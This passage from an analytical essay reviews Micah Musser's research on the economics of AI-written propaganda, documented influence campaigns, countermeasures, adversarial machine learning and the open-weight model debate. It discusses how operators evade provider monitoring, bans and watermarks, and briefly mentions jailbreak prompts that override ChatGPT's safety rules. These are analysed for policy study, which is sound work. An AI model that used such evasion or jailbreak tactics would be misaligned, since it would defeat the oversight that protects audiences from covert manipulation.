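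Musser lists other limits. The data on wages and output are thin and almost entirely Russian. The formulas use a single value of p for a model's performance, although a model that writes good tweets may write poor articles. They also put no value on quality, so they leave out the benefit of better writing to an operation whose staff write clumsily in a foreign language.

Propagandists may not try to minimise costs. A government department whose budget depends on its headcount has little reason to replace its writers. Musser noted that Russian operations made little use of faked video for years after the technology became available, and suspected that ease of use mattered more to propagandists than raw capability. Some might therefore choose a convenient chatbot over a cheaper open model, even if they knew the chatbot's owner was monitoring them.

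### How propagandists have used AI

Narayanan and Kapoor asked readers to rethink the risk if no reports of malicious use had appeared a few months after the LLaMA leak. DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet, began using GPT-3 around 20 September 2023, roughly six months after they wrote. *Generative propaganda* reports that the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times what it had been in its more active period before the change. The researchers could not rule out other changes inside the operation, and they did not know how much it spent.

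The case does not fit Musser's comparison neatly, because DC Weekly had been copying stories from other websites almost word for word, which costs very little, instead of paying people to write original articles. The language model let it rewrite stories from a wider range of sources, including Fox News and Russian state media, with whatever slant the operators wanted. The operators also had AI score articles for importance, apparently to help choose which to use. At least part of the gain was in quality and variety, which Musser's formulas leave out.

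A later campaign fits the prediction about open models better. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,646 French articles from 84 websites in CopyCop, a network that spreads pro-Russian stories. The researchers had several language models rewrite the articles, on the principle that a model changes machine-written text less than human writing. The results pointed to Meta's Llama 3 family and possibly to models from the French company Mistral. Both companies have released models that anyone can download. The method can only suggest which models the operators used, and it cannot show that they chose them to save money or avoid monitoring.

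In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns that used ChatGPT, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian group connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The group used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. It also used it to update its bosses, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

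But most of the original content from the group's fake research centre came from staff in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. It also produced batches of social media comments, the kind of content Musser's paper is about, and these attracted few likes, views or replies.

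OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). The Russian campaign's false claims had drawn fact-checks and official denials. Both campaigns reached people through institutions and editors that their audiences had some reason to trust, and AI made parts of that work easier. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of what makes propaganda difficult.

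The two campaigns also support Musser's suspicion that some propagandists would accept monitoring for convenience. Bans have not always kept them away. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that returned after OpenAI had disrupted it. OpenAI also found more operators using several AI models at once, and its 2026 report of the same name adds that they may use different models at different stages of their work. Musser's formulas, however, assume that an operation chooses one model and stays with it. OpenAI's reports cannot show how common each choice is, because the company sees only its own users and publishes only the cases it detects.

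### Cheaper models and less human review

Falling AI prices do not change Musser's results much, because most of the remaining cost is human labour. If running the model were free, an AI-assisted post in the midpoint example would cost about 8 cents instead of 9. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which applies a similar cost model to computer-security work, similarly finds that accuracy and the cost of correcting errors matter more than the price of the model.

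Less review makes a much bigger difference. In the formulas it means a higher α, and if nobody reviews anything, the labour term disappears and a post costs about a cent. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) compares costs for roughly this case. It estimates that producing ten news articles a day costs about $4,500 a month by hand, $0.30 through Google's Gemini API, or $9 with an open Llama 3 model on rented hardware. The AI figures cover only generation, not the review that makes up most of the cost in Musser's human-machine teams. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) concludes that fully automated production is already feasible, even with small models that operators can run privately.

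Full automation would weaken monitoring further. If r fell from 7 cents to 1 cent, monitoring could cost a propagandist with a nearly equal open model less than $10,000 over ten million posts, down from a maximum of about $67,000. Full automation would also make training a new model more attractive. Musser calculates that a $4.6 million model that needed no human help would pay for itself after 10.7 million posts, compared with writing by hand. That would put such a model within reach of several governments, although they would have little reason to build one if an open model could do the same work.

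When operators stop reviewing drafts, they publish the bad ones too, a drawback that the formulas omit. On 50 of the 84 French websites, Icard and colleagues found traces of the instructions given to the model or other stray machine text. One article still contained a ten-point checklist, generated by the model, that listed condemning President Macron and writing positively about Putin as done. Nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in a sample of ordinary French journalism. Musser had expected language models to avoid this kind of repetition.

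## Countermeasures, open models and the wider debate on AI risk

Monitoring, the countermeasure that the cost model examines in detail, is one of fourteen that Goldstein and colleagues assessed in January 2023. They grouped them by the stage at which each would interrupt a campaign: model construction, model access, content dissemination or belief formation. A propagandist's campaign succeeds only if somebody has built a language model that writes well, the propagandist can access it, the text reaches an audience, and the audience believes it.

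They judged each countermeasure by four criteria. Technical feasibility is whether anyone knows how to carry out the measure. Social feasibility depends on law, incentives and whether one organisation can act alone. Downside risk covers harmful side effects such as censorship, and impact is how far the measure would reduce the threat. A measure can do well on one criterion and fail on another. For example, removing all AI-written text from the internet would end the problem, but nobody can do it. Warning people about such text is easy but would achieve little.

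Three of the fourteen show how the criteria work:

| Countermeasure | Technical feasibility | Social feasibility | Downside risk | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies restrict who uses their models and how | Some already do | Each company gains by being laxer than its rivals | Concentrates power in a few companies | Useful if no comparable open model exists |
| Social media platforms and AI companies trace posts together | Feasible for public posts, perhaps not for encrypted channels | Needs many separate partnerships | May flag the wrong accounts | Depends on how many companies take part |
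| Platforms make users prove they are human | Several methods exist | A platform can act alone | Threatens anonymity | Raises the cost of automated accounts |

To trace posts, an AI company would store what its model writes. A platform that suspected a group of accounts would send over their posts, and the company would check whether one customer had generated them. Whoever runs the accounts can defeat an exact match by changing a few words. A looser match is less certain for any single post but could still identify a large batch. This doesn't work for an open model, because no company holds a record of the output.

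Proof-of-humanity checks target automated accounts. A propagandist could set up an account to post harmless AI-written remarks every few hours, so it looks ordinary, and log in now and then to add something political. Regular checks would disrupt that. But a well-funded operation can hire people to pass them, and an account that has passed may look more trustworthy.

Goldstein and colleagues found no measure that did well on all four criteria. Even training models to be truthful could backfire, because many campaigns use true but slanted material and a truthful model might be more persuasive. Teaching the public to look out for bots may encourage people to dismiss any argument they dislike as fake. A government that refuses to cooperate can build its own model. The team therefore wanted several measures used together, including some that make audiences less receptive to propaganda. Their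 assessments are short judgements with no numbers or weights, so a government could use them to find a proposal's weak point but not to decide which proposal to fund first.

Buchanan, Lohn, Musser and Sedova gave simpler advice in 2021. According to CSET's summary, GPT-3's writing was so hard to tell from a person's that they recommended going after a campaign's infrastructure, such as its fake accounts, instead of trying to work out who or what wrote the text. This is still good advice, because every campaign needs some way to reach people, whichever model it uses, and distribution seems to be the harder part. But investigators have to look beyond social media accounts, since later operations have used websites and a fake research centre.

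### Refusals, monitoring and watermarks

A developer can also train a model to refuse malicious requests, which lowers the share of usable drafts. In the midpoint example of the cost model, cutting that share from 75% to 37.5% would double the cost of a post to about 19 cents, still far below the 36 cents for one written by a person. The share would have to fall below about 20% before human-written posts became cheaper.

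Musser thought refusal training and monitoring were useful mainly where no rival open model existed or where propagandists were slow to switch to one. Some operators might give up on language models altogether after a refusal or a quick ban, though more determined ones would download an open model. Developers of open models can train them to refuse too, but Musser noted that in 2023 fewer did so than companies selling access to their models.

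A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that software can recognise. It can make propaganda easier to detect but does not make it more expensive to produce, so the cost model cannot be used to estimate its value. The methods available in 2023 added the watermark on top of a finished model, and users could remove it or erase it by fine-tuning. Researchers were looking for "deep" watermarks that would survive fine-tuning. Musser thought it might be worth building these into open models if the research succeeded and propagandists mostly used fine-tuned open models. This is the closest the cost paper comes to proposing a remedy for open models, and it does not call for a ban on them.

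The proposal would need both a technical breakthrough and the participation of nearly every developer of a good open model. Goldstein and colleagues pointed out that a short post has little room for a statistical pattern, and that propagandists would switch to models without one. Models that people have already downloaded would remain unmarked.

### Flaws that developers cannot simply patch

Refusals are also weak because users can often trick a model out of them. Soon after ChatGPT's release, people were working together on prompts that made it ignore its safety rules. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) mention this in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* as one example of an attack on an AI system. Attackers can also corrupt a model's training data, extract private information from the model, or alter an image so slightly that people don't notice but the model misreads it.

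The report grew out of a July 2022 workshop organised by CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. Most participants supported its recommendations, but its seventeen authors state that they do not each endorse every one, so any given recommendation may not reflect Musser's own view.

Participants thought existing security practice could handle many AI flaws. Security specialists keep a public list of known flaws, score their severity, and have an agreed procedure for telling a software maker about a flaw before announcing it. Familiar fixes work for some flaws in the ordinary software around a model, such as a poor input filter.

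Flaws in the model itself fit less well. They arise from the training data and training process together, so developers may be unable to predict them. A fix may require retraining, which is expensive, can make the model worse at its normal work and may not succeed. A flaw may exist in one fine-tuned version and not in another. It can also be unclear what counts as an attack, since a person who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera may not be trying to fool it.

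Organisations will therefore often keep a flawed system running and try to limit the damage. Participants at the workshop disagreed about how long such flaws should be kept secret. Researchers normally keep a flaw quiet until the maker has a patch ready. One participant argued that if no patch is possible, the secrecy should last longer, because announcing the flaw only helps attackers. Another argued that users should be told at once so they can protect themselves. The participants did not settle the matter.

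The report makes eleven recommendations. It advises organisations to consider security at every stage of building and using AI, to share information about attacks, and to tell people when an AI system influences an important decision about them, such as one on credit or housing. It advises governments to fund security research and free defensive tools, and to provide test facilities as well as written standards. One participant complained that adding a model to a product takes "two lines of code", while defending it can take hundreds.

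Musser and his co-authors advised against changing anti-hacking law for the time being. The main US statute mostly concerns unauthorised access to a computer, and many attacks on AI need no such access. But a new offence of "AI hacking" could easily be too broad, and other laws probably already cover malicious attacks, so they preferred to see how the courts ruled first. They were also cautious because so little was known about attacks outside the laboratory. As of September 2022, they could find only one entry about a machine learning model in the main US database of software flaws.

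Open models are even harder to patch, because a company cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. A company that controls its model can at least replace it for every user at once.

### Who can enforce the law

Arnold and Musser took a similar approach to AI law in August 2023, looking at what existing institutions could do before proposing new ones. They agreed that new measures were needed, but thought many existing laws already covered the harms people worried about. Under US employment law, for example, it is a warning sign if one group passes a selection process at less than 80% of another group's rate, whether a person or a program made the selection. Yet the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had not yet accused any particular AI company of breaking the law.

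Part of the explanation was caution. The FTC first treated careless data security as an unfair practice in 2002, but no court explicitly confirmed its authority to do so until 2015. Arnold and Musser put more weight on procedure: who may sue, what evidence counts and who hears the dispute. Until the mid-19th century, someone hurt in a stagecoach crash could sue the driver but could not testify, because courts barred witnesses with an interest in the outcome. Injured factory workers also had rights that few could afford to use, until American states replaced lawsuits with a simpler claims system. In the 1970s Congress let private citizens sue polluters, so enforcement no longer depended entirely on government agencies.

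These examples don't fully support the claim that procedure matters more than the content of the law. The factory reforms changed workers' rights as well as the process, because they removed the need to prove that the employer was at fault. Arnold and Musser acknowledge this and say only that procedure matters more "in some cases".

Arnold and Musser's argument applies better to AI companies than to propagandists. A person refused welfare by a faulty program knows about the refusal and can identify the agency responsible. Someone misled by a covert campaign may never find out, and the people behind it may be in Russia. Open models also make it harder to decide whom to sue, since one company may have trained the model, another hosted it and an anonymous user fine-tuned it. There may be no usage records to show what happened. Arnold and Musser do not discuss open models, but their questions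 about the burden of proof and access to evidence would be hard to answer in such cases.

### Whether to restrict open models

By 2026 the debate had moved from propaganda to cyber attacks and biological weapons, and open models had become much stronger. Writers now usually call them "open-weight" models, because developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, but not necessarily the training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

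Open models' lag behind the frontier varies with the subject and the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that a British government institute had estimated four to seven months. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, since developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen.

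The strongest argument for restriction is that publication is irreversible. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's researchers showed that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could use such fixes to build working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A closed model might do the same, but its owner would have a chance to notice.

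An industry letter of 24 July 2026 defended open models, arguing that they widen access and give users more control, and more than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* exaggerates when it calls open models the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism, but dissidents do have good reason to want a model that no company can monitor or switch off. Such a model prevents companies from monitoring propagandists, but for the same reason it protects people from surveillance.

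Many participants in the debate have money at stake. Nvidia, which organised the letter, sells the chips that run open models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence attracted attention. Anthropic, which has released no open models, did not sign but said it opposed a blanket ban. Masnick, a strong critic of restrictions, accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

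A ban would also face practical and legal obstacles. An American law would not stop Chinese companies from publishing models. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban at all. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

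Under Musser's cost model, the case for restricting AI models seems much weaker for propaganda than for cyber attacks. In one scenario, Musser assumed for illustration that every draft from GPT-4 was usable for social media posts. GPT-4 scores about 126 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, while Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores about 152. Anyone can already download a more capable model than GPT-4, so if GPT-4 was good enough for propaganda, restricting future models would hardly change a propagandist's costs.

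The newest abilities matter more in cyber attacks. A six-month lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to use a closed model to find and fix flaws before every attacker has an equally good one. That favours delaying the release of a dangerous model, or testing it first, over banning open models in general. Goldstein and colleagues listed staged release and safety review before publication among the norms developers could adopt. Software makers can also protect themselves, in the Firefox case by shortening the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

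### China, computing power and the "AI race"

In 2023 Musser wrote in The Diplomat that China "isn't particularly interested in leapfrogging the U.S." in generative AI. Three years later this looks wrong as a guide to where China was heading. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open model in January 2025, and the leading open models in Epoch AI's May 2026 data are mostly Chinese. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for China to "encourage open source and openness".

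Parts of the article hold up better. Musser doubted that China could overtake the United States, and the best closed models are still American. Musser also expected the Chinese government to worry about political control. In the same speech Xi asked for security and "controllability", and Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them with openness. Musser gave too little weight to Chinese companies' own reasons for building language models and to the chance that the government's attitude would change.

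The article's warning about the word "race" does not depend entirely on that forecast, because real competition increases the danger of hastily releasing poorly understood technology. Musser feared that American leaders who believed in a race would accept such releases and put too much faith in limiting China's access to chips.

The doubts about chips go back to a January 2022 CSET report, *AI and Compute*, in which Lohn and Musser predicted that the computing power used to train the largest models could not keep growing at its recent rate, roughly fivefold a year between 2012 and 2020. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and recommended investing in talent. Growth has slowed less than they expected. By Epoch AI's estimates, one of them speculative, training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 24 times as much computing power as training GPT-4, released in March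 2023. That is roughly a fourfold rise each year.

But they were right about algorithms. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores far above GPT-4, though Epoch AI estimates that it took about a quarter as much computing power to train. Better algorithms also limit what governments can achieve by restricting hardware, an option in the January 2023 framework.

Musser and four colleagues then surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for CSET's *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023). *Resource Democratization*, a later paper based on this work, reports that researchers worried more about finding talent and data than about access to computing power. This describes what held back ordinary projects, and the largest models may have different needs. Musser argued in The Hill that policy should suit the whole field, not just "a few important but anomalous language models", which have since become central to the field.

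### Catastrophic risk

Musser has written very little about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. His clearest statement is in the article with Arnold, where they write that the public is "placed at risk from future AI systems of potentially existential danger". The phrase appears in a list of people whom AI may affect, after workers who lose their jobs and groups harmed by biased programs. They give no probability or date for such a disaster and do not explain how it would happen.

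Musser has not endorsed a pause either. The Diplomat article criticises the fear that China would leap ahead as a reason for rejecting the six-month pause proposed in 2023, but it does not say that the pause was a good idea. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would go much further than that proposal by outlawing AI far beyond human ability and pausing advanced development, as Reason reports in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

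Supporters of a ban would find Arnold and Musser's approach inadequate if it relied on lawsuits after the event, because nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction. Arnold and Musser do ask whether enforcers must wait for harm or can act beforehand, for example by getting a court order to stop a dangerous practice, but they don't answer the question.

Musser's writings have more in common with the views of Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to transform society but think that people and organisations will determine how quickly, and they call for institutional reform and a more resilient society. Musser similarly noticed that propagandists were slow to adopt faked video, and wrote with Arnold about the institutions that enforce the law. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also take a position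 on superintelligence and on AI that automates AI research, two subjects on which Musser has published no view.
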